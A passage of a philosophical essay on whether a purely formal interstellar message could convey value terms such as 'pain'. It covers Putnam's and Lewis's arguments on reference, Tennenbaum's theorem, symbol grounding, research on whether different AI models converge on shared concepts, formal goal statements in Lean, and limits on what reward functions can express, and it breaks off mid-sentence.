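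A consistent message about an infinite universe that contains a planet with people in pain would therefore also be true of the natural numbers on some reading, with "Pain" standing for a set of numbers. Putnam applied this to science. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, he concluded that even an ideal theory, which fits all the evidence, would not determine a unique reference relation. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, says Putnam's opponents have to explain what makes a reading the intended one if fitting every observation and theoretical requirement is not enough.

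Lewis (1984) argues in *Putnam's Paradox* that the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem adds little. Simpler reasoning, which Lewis credits to Newman, already shows that almost any world can satisfy almost any consistent theory if it contains enough things. The theorem adds only that any infinite number of things is enough. Ada's swap with the flint is also the more worrying case for a sender, because a receiver that took the whole message to be about numbers would probably not try to act on it, but one that took it to be about stones might.

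### Why arithmetic fares better

The first-order Peano axioms for arithmetic also have unintended readings, called nonstandard models. Each model contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra elements larger than all of them. Addition in these models gives the usual answer for any two ordinary numbers, unlike addition modulo 5 or Kripke's "quus", which give some answers that contradict the axioms.

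In 1959, Stanley Tennenbaum found a way to tell nonstandard models from the ordinary numbers. He proved that the ordinary numbers are the only countable model of Peano arithmetic with computable operations. A model is countable if its elements can be labeled 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its addition is computable if some program can take the labels of any two elements and return the label of their sum. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2024) analyzes and generalizes the theorem.

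*Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Smith 2014) gives a full proof, which begins with a task that no program can carry out. Every program is assigned a number, and the task is to sort programs by what they output when given their own numbers. The sorter must output 1 for every program that outputs 0, and 0 for every program that outputs 1. For every other program, it may output either 0 or 1. Such a sorter would fail when given its own number, because if it output 1, it should have output 0, and if it output 0, it should have output 1.

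Every nonstandard model contains an element c whose prime factors encode a correct sorting of all the programs. Program n gets a 1 exactly when the nth prime divides c. An ordinary number has only finitely many prime factors, but c is larger than every ordinary number and can have infinitely many. Now suppose that addition in the model were computable. To find out whether 5 divides c, a program could try the elements e one after another until

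c = e + e + e + e + e + r

for some remainder r from 0 to 4. Division with a remainder works in every model of Peano arithmetic, so the search would always end, and 5 divides c exactly when r is 0. The same method would work for every other prime. The program could therefore sort all the programs, which is impossible, so addition in a nonstandard model cannot be computable. A similar proof covers multiplication.

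A receiver that has to calculate is therefore limited to the structure of the ordinary numbers, but it can use anything as the numbers, such as strokes, pulses or pebbles. The swap argument applies here too, but it doesn't matter for arithmetic, because any sequence with the right structure works equally well. Pain is different, because four things that merely have the structure of a world with pain in it cannot replace a person in pain.

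### What the theorem takes for granted

Button and Smith (2012), in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, object to using the theorem to explain how anyone can mean the ordinary numbers. They imagine a skeptic, Thoralf, who wonders how our words can pick out these numbers and not a nonstandard model. By the theorem, addition and multiplication are not computable in any countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic, so one could reply to Thoralf that we mean the numbers on which they are computable. But a function is computable if a computer would deliver its value after a finite number of steps, and a finite number is just an ordinary number, so Thoralf will ask how anyone grasps "finite".

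Button and Smith offer a much easier theorem for comparison, which says that a model is standard if each element has only finitely many elements below it. Nobody expects that theorem to satisfy the skeptic Thoralf. The philosophers Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten proposed treating computation as a practical skill with signs, which would not need a theory of finite numbers. Button and Smith reply that people have only calculated with fairly small numbers, and that describing what they could do in principle means mentioning an arbitrary finite number of steps, which brings back Thoralf's question.

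This is a good reply to someone who wants to refute Thoralf, but a sender does not have to refute him. A receiver with a working computer already runs calculations that end, even if neither side can define "finite" without circularity. Button and Smith also doubt that Thoralf has a genuine problem about his own language, because he has to understand talk of different models to raise it. Smith finds the question more sensible when it is about aliens. If we saw aliens endorse something like Peano arithmetic, we could reasonably ask what, if anything, makes it a theory of the ordinary numbers. A receiver of our message could ask the same about our arithmetic.

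A sender could also use second-order logic, in which "every" can range over sets of numbers. Only one structure then fits Peano's axioms, provided that the receiver understands "every set" as the sender does. Tim Button and Sean Walsh developed a newer account along these lines. In *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, Picollo and Waxman think this account has limits but accept that it arguably explains how people pick out unique mathematical structures.

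### Whether calculation could fix a value term

A computability requirement like the one in Tennenbaum's theorem would not settle what the word "pain" refers to. Suppose a sender requires that the receiver be able to compute which beings the word applies to, and a device can detect Ada's pain. With a list of the swaps, the same device could also detect which stone had the swapped property, so both readings would meet the requirement. Tennenbaum's theorem works because nonstandard models differ in structure from the ordinary numbers, but the swapped world has the same structure as the original.

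However, some parts of a value specification, such as "total", "equal share" and "twice as much", are purely structural. A formal language should convey these about as well as it conveys arithmetic.

The usual axioms for a ranking do not settle which direction is "better". They require that any two outcomes be comparable, and that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. These axioms remain true if "bad" replaces "good" throughout. A receiver could therefore learn the order of the sender's entire ranking correctly but mistake the worst outcome for the best.

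The symbol O has a similar weakness. In the standard logic of obligation, whatever follows from one's obligations is also obligatory, and nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The same laws hold for the beliefs of a perfectly logical person, who believes whatever follows from their beliefs and never believes both a statement and its negation. A receiver could therefore take O to mean "we believe that". The formula for "relieve pain" would then express a belief that no pain lasts longer than a moment, which would not give the receiver anything to do.

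### Harnad's two dictionaries

Newman and Putnam consider people who can compare their symbols with the world and find too many ways to match them. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) starts with a machine that has only symbols. Harnad uses "symbol system" to mean a formal language written in arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or states of a computer. People can interpret such a system, but he asks how it could have a meaning that did not come from its interpreters' heads.

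Harnad's comparison with a dictionary written only in Chinese has two versions. In the first, an adult who already speaks another language tries to learn Chinese from the dictionary alone. Harnad calls this difficult but not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient languages do something similar. They can rely on their first language, their experience of the world, word statistics, and guesses about what the writers were likely to discuss. In the second, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone. Harnad considers this impossible and adds that the whole of Chinese literature would not help, nor would anything else that people can write in symbols.

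Language models have since learned to use Chinese very well, mostly from text, but Harnad accepted that a machine might perform well without knowing what its words refer to.

An alien with senses and a life of its own is in the position of the adult for most words, so its task is difficult but not impossible. For some words, it may still be in the position of the infant. Harnad uses the zebra to show how someone can learn a new word from a description. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes by sight could use the formula "horse & stripes" to identify a zebra the first time they saw one. The new word inherits its grounding from the old ones, so a sender would only have to ground a small basic vocabulary.

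The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain using words such as "unpleasant", "experience" and "tissue damage", which an alien might need to understand already. An alien with a body probably knows about damage. But if nothing had ever been unpleasant for it, the definition would not tell it what pain is, just as "a horse with stripes" would not explain "zebra" to someone who had seen stripes but never a horse.

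### Causes, and "just more theory"

Many philosophers think that what a word refers to depends partly on what causes people to use it. On a causal theory of reference, "pain" refers to pain because pains, not flints, have led people to say the word. This would rule out the swapped reading of Ada's world.

Putnam replied that the causal theory is "just more theory", because anyone who states it has to use the word "causes", which is as open to reinterpretation as any other. Suppose the sender adds a sentence saying that pains caused people to introduce the symbol Pain. Under a shuffled reading, "causes" can stand for a shuffled relation, and the new sentence comes out true along with the rest.

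Lewis thinks Putnam has confused two requirements. A causal theorist requires that words really stand in the right causal relation to what they refer to. Putnam treats this as a requirement that sentences about causation come out true, which is much easier to meet. Lewis admits that a skeptic can keep the debate going forever by asking what the words in each new answer refer to, but he says a theory can be true even if its defenders can't win that debate.

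Lewis's distinction seems right about what makes words refer, but it is less help to a sender, who cannot transmit a causal relation, only sentences about one. If a causal theory is true, the symbol Pain in the message refers to pain because pains led people to design it, whether or not anyone on the other planet realizes this. The receiver might even come to refer to pain by copying the symbol, as someone can overhear a stranger's name and repeat it without knowing who the stranger is, but that would not enable it to relieve anyone's pain.

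Putnam's phrase "just more theory" fits messages better than it fits language in general. If the sender describes a constraint on how to interpret the message, that description is part of the message and must be interpreted too. A constraint can narrow the receiver's choices only if the receiver was subject to it before reading about it.

### Properties that are easier to mean

Lewis's proposal, which he adapted from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, is a constraint of this kind. He held that most of the countless classes of things are miscellaneous, and that only a small elite have boundaries that follow real similarities in nature. These elite classes are more eligible to be what a word refers to, and eligibility comes in degrees. Silver things rank above metal things, green things rank lower, and grue things lower still. An object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in one of his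 sentences, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe ranks very low, but he could still refer to it. On his account, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making what people say true and giving their words eligible referents.

In Lewis's view, the most elite properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less elite the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the fundamental ones. Cats and pencils require long chains, and arbitrary collections require far longer ones.

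This means accepting a claim Newman had found absurd, that some relations and properties are objectively more important than others. Putnam called Lewis's view "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover the elite properties, so anyone who takes physics at face value should agree that some classifications are better than others. His answer is strong for mass and charge, but it gives less support to any particular ranking of everyday properties such as pain, which are far removed from those physicists study.

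Lewis's constraint easily handles the pure swap. Defining "has been swapped with someone in pain" takes the whole definition of pain plus a list of swaps, so pain itself is more eligible. The wet flint is a harder case because wetness is much closer to physics than pain is. If a message is true on both readings, Lewis's constraint favors wetness.

A longer message would exclude wetness but leave other meanings closer to pain, such as activity in the nerves that respond to injury. This activity is probably easier to define in physical terms than pain, and it would fit nearly every sentence a sender was likely to write about blows, burns and cries. The pain association says the two are different. The sender could add examples of people in pain without any detectable injury, and these might lead the receiver to choose pain, but only if the receiver did not dismiss them as errors.

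Lewis expected some indeterminacy to remain even between speakers of one language. He conceded that the undetached parts of a rabbit, W. V. Quine's example, seem only slightly less eligible as referents than the rabbit. His theory also concerns what a word refers to, so it could help a receiver only if the receiver tended to notice the same properties that make something an eligible referent. Experiments would have to test whether different minds do this.

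### Anchors in the signal

Anchors avoid the "just more theory" reply because a receiver can observe them directly instead of reading about them. It can count the pulses of Lincos and time the dashes. Newman's solution was similar. He thought a description of structure becomes informative once people know one of the relations directly. Sender and receiver both directly know one such relation, the order of events in a signal.

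Anchors limit which swaps are possible. Suppose the physics lessons have taught the receiver to measure mass in kilograms, and the message gives Ada's mass as 60 kilograms and the flint's as 2. If "mass" has to keep its meaning, swapping Ada with the flint makes both sentences false. The only swaps left are between things that are alike in every anchored respect, and with enough physics there will be hardly any. The name a then refers to Ada, and the property called Pain belongs to her rather than to the flint.

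The symbol for pain still has no fixed referent. The receiver knows that Ada has the property and that Tom and the stones do not. It may also know that the property often follows blows and often precedes cries. But Newman's argument still applies on a smaller scale, because any property with those connections would make the message true. Ruling out the wet flint is real progress, but injury, nerve activity and a disposition to cry out all remain possible. The receiver has to guess which property the examples are meant to share, much as people have to choose between green and grue.

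It is also doubtful that an anchored message is still formal language alone. Latronico reports that Freudenthal thought the main weakness of earlier logical languages was that they lacked an "anchor to reality", because they defined their words only through one another. But the anchors he added are not in the formal part of Lincos. A Lean proof retyped with different symbols would still prove the same theorem if the rules were changed to match, whereas the Lincos lesson on durations would be lost if a letter replaced the three-second dash. The anchors also don't fit Harnad's definition, which requires arbitrary tokens, because five pulses are not an arbitrary sign for five.

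Strictly speaking, an anchored message is a formal language plus a few samples of the world. Even if the sender may use these samples, a signal cannot contain a sample of pain the way it contains a sample of three seconds.

A program might be an exception. Philosophers disagree about whether an exact enough simulation of a human nervous system would feel pain. If it would, code alone could produce an instance of pain inside the receiver's computer when the receiver ran the simulation. The receiver would still have to work out which of the billions of changing numbers the word "pain" referred to, and the sender would have caused the kind of pain that the message asked the receiver to relieve.

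## Whether different minds form the same concepts

A receiver that has narrowed the symbol Pain down to pain, injury or nerve activity can choose among them much more easily if it already sorts the world as the sender does. Children seem to have this advantage. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Lewis's natural properties would help an alien in the same way, but only if it noticed the same ones we do.

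### What matters at a distance

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that for most physical systems, only a small part of the information about the system matters far away from it. A flask of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. Under the hypothesis, these short summaries are also the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. Wentworth hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and write them in a standard format.

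A sender only needs the receiver to be able to work out the sender's concepts from its own. This requirement can be met even when two minds divide the world differently, as people with nearly identical brains already do. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but an English speaker can learn that distinction in a minute.

### A condition for translating concepts

Wentworth and Lorell consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, which is something neither of them observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell found conditions that guarantee Alice's variable can be computed from Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

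She can be sure exactly when her variable, Λ, meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once Alice knows Λ, she learns nothing more about X₂ by observing X₁. Redundancy means that she could work out Λ from either observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. For example, let X₁ be the first 500 rolls of a loaded die, X₂ the next 500, and Λ the die's bias. Alice can estimate the bias well from either half, and once she knows the bias, she learns nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias is a natural latent, at least approximately.

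The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so everything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. Alice's Λ is something they have in common, since it can be computed from either one, so Bob's variable must contain enough information to compute it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable. Alice's variable must therefore meet the redundancy condition, which is that it can be computed from each of these, if it is to be computable from any variable Bob might choose.

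The theorem allows for some error. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch alone would leave her with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a single fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same outcome.

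Pain fits these conditions poorly, at least if the observations are outward signs. Suppose X₁ is Ada's cry today and X₂ is her limp tomorrow. Pain does not fully explain the connection between them, because a damaged joint can cause a limp even when it no longer hurts. Redundancy also fails, since neither sign is enough to establish pain, and Jeffrey Lawson, whom surgeons had paralyzed, could show neither. Pain might still be a natural latent over other observations, such as the activity of two brain regions, but that would have to be demonstrated.

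Even for temperature, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say the two agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem counts two variables as equivalent if each can be computed from the other, so it does not distinguish a ranking from its reverse. It also assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same observations, but an alien with different senses might never make those observations.

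### Comparing pictures with captions

Researchers can use neural networks to test whether different learners arrive at similar concepts. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and tends to give similar inputs similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their embeddings converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The paper gives three reasons: fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favor simple solutions. The last reason resembles Minsky's argument for a shared arithmetic.

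To test the idea, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, and the ten whose captions a language model placed closest to its caption. The score is the share of pictures on both lists, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

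Researchers have since challenged both the measurements and the conclusion. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Longer embeddings raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, of which researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions and measured how much similarity remained when the captions didn't match the pictures. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are. Shi,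 Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the overall trend, so they consider the question open.

*Back into Plato's Cave* raises a more serious problem for a sender. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) noticed that with only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbor because nothing closer is available. When they searched among 15 million pictures, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might now sensibly pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might just as sensibly pick a caption about the same make of car.

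The models still agreed on broad categories as the collection grew. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest hundredth of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the score hardly changed with the collection's size. Longer captions narrowed the gap only up to between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail does not explain all of it. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the world as a species perceives it. For example, a tick perceives differences in temperature, and a bat perceives echoes.

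The newest test is more favorable to the hypothesis. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues compared 21 language models with a vision model, using photographs that people had described in detail. Models that did better on a general knowledge test agreed more with the vision model. The correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when the captions were cut to a tenth of their length. The best agreement scores between pictures and text exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. But each comparison used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbors, so it again measured mostly broad categories. Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between agreement and skill at mathematical word problems, so a receiver's skill with equations may be a poor guide to whether it sorts visible things as people do.

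For "relieve pain", broad agreement might be enough to separate animals from stones but not pain from injury. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the further objection that a resemblance between two models' embeddings may be a spurious correlation and does not by itself determine what they represent. It recommends also looking at how a system uses its representations to carry out tasks. For pain, that would mean checking whether a receiver used the concept to predict when people seek relief, as well as whether it placed the word near "injury".

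### Matching two codes without a dictionary

A receiver could use shared structure if it could find the match without paired examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Different models give the same sentence completely different numbers, so nobody can compare their embeddings directly. The researchers trained a program called vec2vec to translate between two models' embeddings, using a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other, so it never saw the same passage embedded by both.

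Three requirements guided the training:

- a second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones
- translating an embedding into the other code and back should return the original
- passages that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards

When Jha and colleagues removed either of the last two requirements, accuracy dropped to zero. To test a translation, they checked whether it landed closer to the correct embedding than to any other, usually out of 8,192:

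| Material | Correct matches, worst to best pair of models |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and passages from Wikipedia | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets (out of 800) | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 1% to 100% |
| Wikipedia material, from text models into CLIP | 0% to 35% |
| Wikipedia material, from CLIP into text models | 0% to 72% |

CLIP is a model trained on pictures together with captions. The perfect scores on medical records came only from pairs of models built on the same underlying network, while pairs built on different networks reached at most 60 percent. Vec2vec also needed a lot of data. With 10,000 passages from one of the models instead of a million, it found the right match 1 percent of the time. With 50,000, it did so 81 percent of the time.

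The vec2vec result is the best experimental support so far for the astronomer Jean Heidmann's suggestion that a civilization could simply transmit its encyclopedia. It is consistent with Newman's theorem because vec2vec uses one relation, closeness of meaning, that both models have already learned. But both models learned it from human writing, and the results were much weaker for medical records, which differed from the training material. A short formal message would give a receiver far less to work with.

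### What a translator needs to share with whales

Whales are a harder case because they have not learned from human writing. Some members of Project CETI, a research group that hopes to understand sperm whales, asked how much a translator could achieve without paired examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) present their answer in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. The translator chooses the translations that are most plausible under a model of what is likely to be true. The language model GPT-3, for example, assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than a thousand times the probability of the same sentence with "father".

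A small puzzle shows how this can work. A reader knows these facts about the sea:

- Sharks eat sharks.
- Sharks eat salmon.
- Salmon eat herring.
- Herring eat small crustaceans.

The reader then receives three Welsh sentences:

- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*

*Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and sharks are the only animals on the list that eat their own kind. *Eog* must then be salmon and *bennog* herring.

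Goldwasser and colleagues proved a limit on the translator's errors in random puzzles of this type. Up to a constant factor, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most

log n / (α² d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

The number of things the reader knows about is n, the number mentioned in the foreign language is r, and the number of sentences received is m. The average number of facts about each thing is d, and α measures how far the two sides' facts agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for complete agreement. Sending more sentences shrinks the second term but not the first. If agreement falls by half, the first term becomes four times as large, and only four times as many facts about each thing can offset this. A richer language is therefore easier to translate, which is a reason not to keep an interstellar message brief.

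However, the formula describes an average, so a translator could be right about 99 percent of sentences and wrong about every sentence that mentions pain. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a similar problem for a mermaid fluent in both English and whale, whose best translation of some remarks about sonar might be "(something about echolocation)". An alien without pain might likewise translate a sentence about pain as "something about damage". The theory also assumes that a correct translator exists among the candidates, and it doesn't account for how long a computer would take to find it.

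They also describe a conversation through a faulty translator in which both sides find everything they hear natural, so neither would have a reason to suspect an error.

### The octopus on the cable

Goldwasser and colleagues give the translator plenty of knowledge about the world, while Bender and Koller (2020) consider a reader who lacks it in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them.

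The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can congratulate her because similar news has led to congratulations before. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not invent a useful answer, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They conclude that a system trained only on form (the words without anything they refer to) has no way to learn meaning. According to a summary of *Climbing towards NLU*, they define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The octopus is in a similar position to Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese dictionary.

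Language models have since learned more from form than the story suggests. Huh and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that models trained on text arrange colors much as human perception does, with similar colors close together. They got roughly the same arrangement from how often colors occur near each other in photographs. They also cite work in which language models trained only on text wrote programs that drew pictures good enough to train a vision system.

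Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a simple formula could recover the approximate latitude and longitude of a place from the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model trained on text. But they fitted the formula using real coordinates, so they supplied the connection between the model's internal activity and locations on Earth.

An experiment with the board game Othello comes closer to a purely formal message. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves from long lists of earlier moves, in which each square was an arbitrary symbol. They didn't tell the network that there was a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match. The network had learned how the game worked from symbols alone. But the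 lists contained no information about whether the pieces were plastic discs or patches of light, and the network could predict legal moves without it.

Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears. This is evidence against the prediction that a system trained on form alone would fail at such requests, at least if it is trained on enough text. It does not settle whether the system understands what a bear is. The amount of text makes a large difference. The octopus overheard two people, whereas language models are trained on the writing of millions, including many who had met bears.

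### Models that learned from the same species

The main weakness of all this evidence is that the models share a human source. Language models learn from what people write, and vision models mostly from photographs people took, so even a vision model that has never seen a caption has learned from human choices about what to photograph. Huh and colleagues admit that researchers also tend to design systems that imitate human reasoning, which could make the systems alike even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible.

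Different senses also limit agreement because they capture different information. The mathematical argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds only if every sense captures all the information about an event, so that someone could in principle reconstruct the event from what was seen, heard or written. Real senses lose information; for example, touch can convey a shape but not its color. Huh and colleagues therefore expect two systems to agree only to the extent that they have the same information.

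Some evidence suggests that people who lack a sense can still acquire concepts related to it. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that some people blind from birth understand verbs about seeing as accurately as sighted people do. Huh and colleagues cite research showing that children who gain sight after being born blind quickly learn to match the shapes they see with those they know by touch. But these people had human brains and bodies and grew up among sighted speakers. A better test would compare systems trained on data that people had neither selected nor described, such as recordings of sonar or chemical traces. If broad categories such as "animal" still emerged, that would be much stronger evidence that aliens would form them too.

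Some convergence between very different minds still seems likely. A solid object blocks light, reflects sound and resists touch, so several senses could detect it independently. Natural latents require this redundancy, which should make different minds more likely to share concepts such as object, distance and temperature. The redundancy gives less reason to expect them to share concepts that depend on being a certain kind of creature.

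### Whether moral concepts converge

The experiments on pictures and captions did not test moral concepts, and it is hard to see how they could. Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of an idea that is easy to write but hard to show in an image. Two language models would probably agree that torture is worse than lying, but both could have learned this from people.

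In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperative behavior, such as helping relatives, returning favors and dividing resources fairly. The judgments they found were almost always favorable. This suggests that approval of cooperation is common among humans, though all humans belong to one social species.

Also in 2019, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues compared words for emotions in 2,474 languages by checking which emotions each language names with the same word. The meanings varied widely between language families, but all the families distinguished pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and calm ones from intense ones. AI models similarly share coarse categories but differ in finer ones. A sender might therefore convey Freudenthal's *Ben* and *Mal* more easily than the name of a particular feeling.

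Wentworth also separates the things people care about from the values themselves. He thinks the things are probably natural abstractions, but is less certain about the values. An alien could have concepts close to ours of a body, an injury and a death, which all leave traces in many places, but have no concept of something being wrong. A sender could then write "keep these bodies uninjured", and the receiver might know which bodies and injuries the sender meant. That instruction would do nothing for people like Isabel Jordan, whose pain had no detectable injury.

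## Goals written in formal languages for machines

A sender who wants a receiver to prove a theorem can state that goal in a formal language alone. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement it proves is short. In slightly simplified notation, it is

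∀ s : ℂ, ( ζ(s) = 0 and s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} and s ≠ 1 ) → re(s) = 1/2

The Riemann hypothesis, as written in Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns it a meaningless one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reports on the project that added the statement to Mathlib. The goal was therefore written in a formal language before anyone knew how to reach it.

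None of the checks on the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis required anyone to understand it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

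A formal language can specify a goal to a machine when both the goal and its achievement are strings of symbols, because it then doesn't matter what else the symbols might stand for. "Relieve pain" is different because something has to happen to a person in pain.

### Proving the wrong statement

Even in mathematics, a formal statement can fail to express what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

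∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

This statement is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice the mistake, because no proof of the statement could compile. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author tried to fix this by requiring a to be positive, but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below 0, so the statement would apply to no numbers, and a machine could prove it immediately.

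A statement's name does not guarantee its meaning either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write something complicated and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Checking that a statement means what it should can also take a lot of work. According to a post on Xena, a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement was correct was that a machine had proved it. The post also looks at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

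In each case, a person has to compare the formal statement with an idea outside the formal system. Mathematicians can do this well because they share the idea and have had a long time to make it precise.

### Numbers for states and actions

For goals about the world, AI researchers have mostly used reward functions. A reward function R gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and a learning system tries to make the total large:

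R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the first reward, R₁ the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. Unlike an interstellar sender, the programmer does not have to explain that larger numbers are better, because the machine's training already favors them.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a designer cannot convey some tasks to a learning agent through Markov rewards alone. These rewards, the standard kind, depend only on the current step and not on what came before. For example, they cannot convey the task of crossing a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The result shows that a common assumption among researchers, that a reward function can express any goal, is false for Markov rewards.

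A medical task with the same structure as one of their examples shows why. A robot visits two patients in turn and gives each drug A or drug B. Either drug will do, but both patients must get the same one. Let q_A and q_B be the rewards for giving the second patient A or B.

1. Giving A to both must beat giving A and then B, so q_A > q_B.
2. Giving B to both must beat giving B and then A, so q_B > q_A.

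No numbers can meet both conditions. The programmer could get around this by adding the first patient's drug to the state description, but would then have to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Rewards that depend on the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from them becomes impractical. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward functions used together can pick out any set of fixed policies, where a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state.

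Some counterexamples don't matter in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reproduces one in which the good and bad policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. But when Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, they found that, under nearly all the conditions they tried, rewards could not express some of the tasks. They also devised algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists.

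They also prove that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward function expresses it in both. This result is worse for a sender, because Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, and someone writing to an unknown planet doesn't know the recipient's environment.

### Rules about what happens when

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few symbols to ordinary logic:

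- □P means that P is true from now on.
- ◇P means that P is true now or at some later time.
- P U Q means that P stays true until Q becomes true, and that Q does become true.

The rule about the two patients is now easy to write. If A means "the robot gives drug A" and B means "the robot gives drug B", and we count only the moments when it gives a drug, then □A ∨ □B covers it. A first attempt at the running example might be

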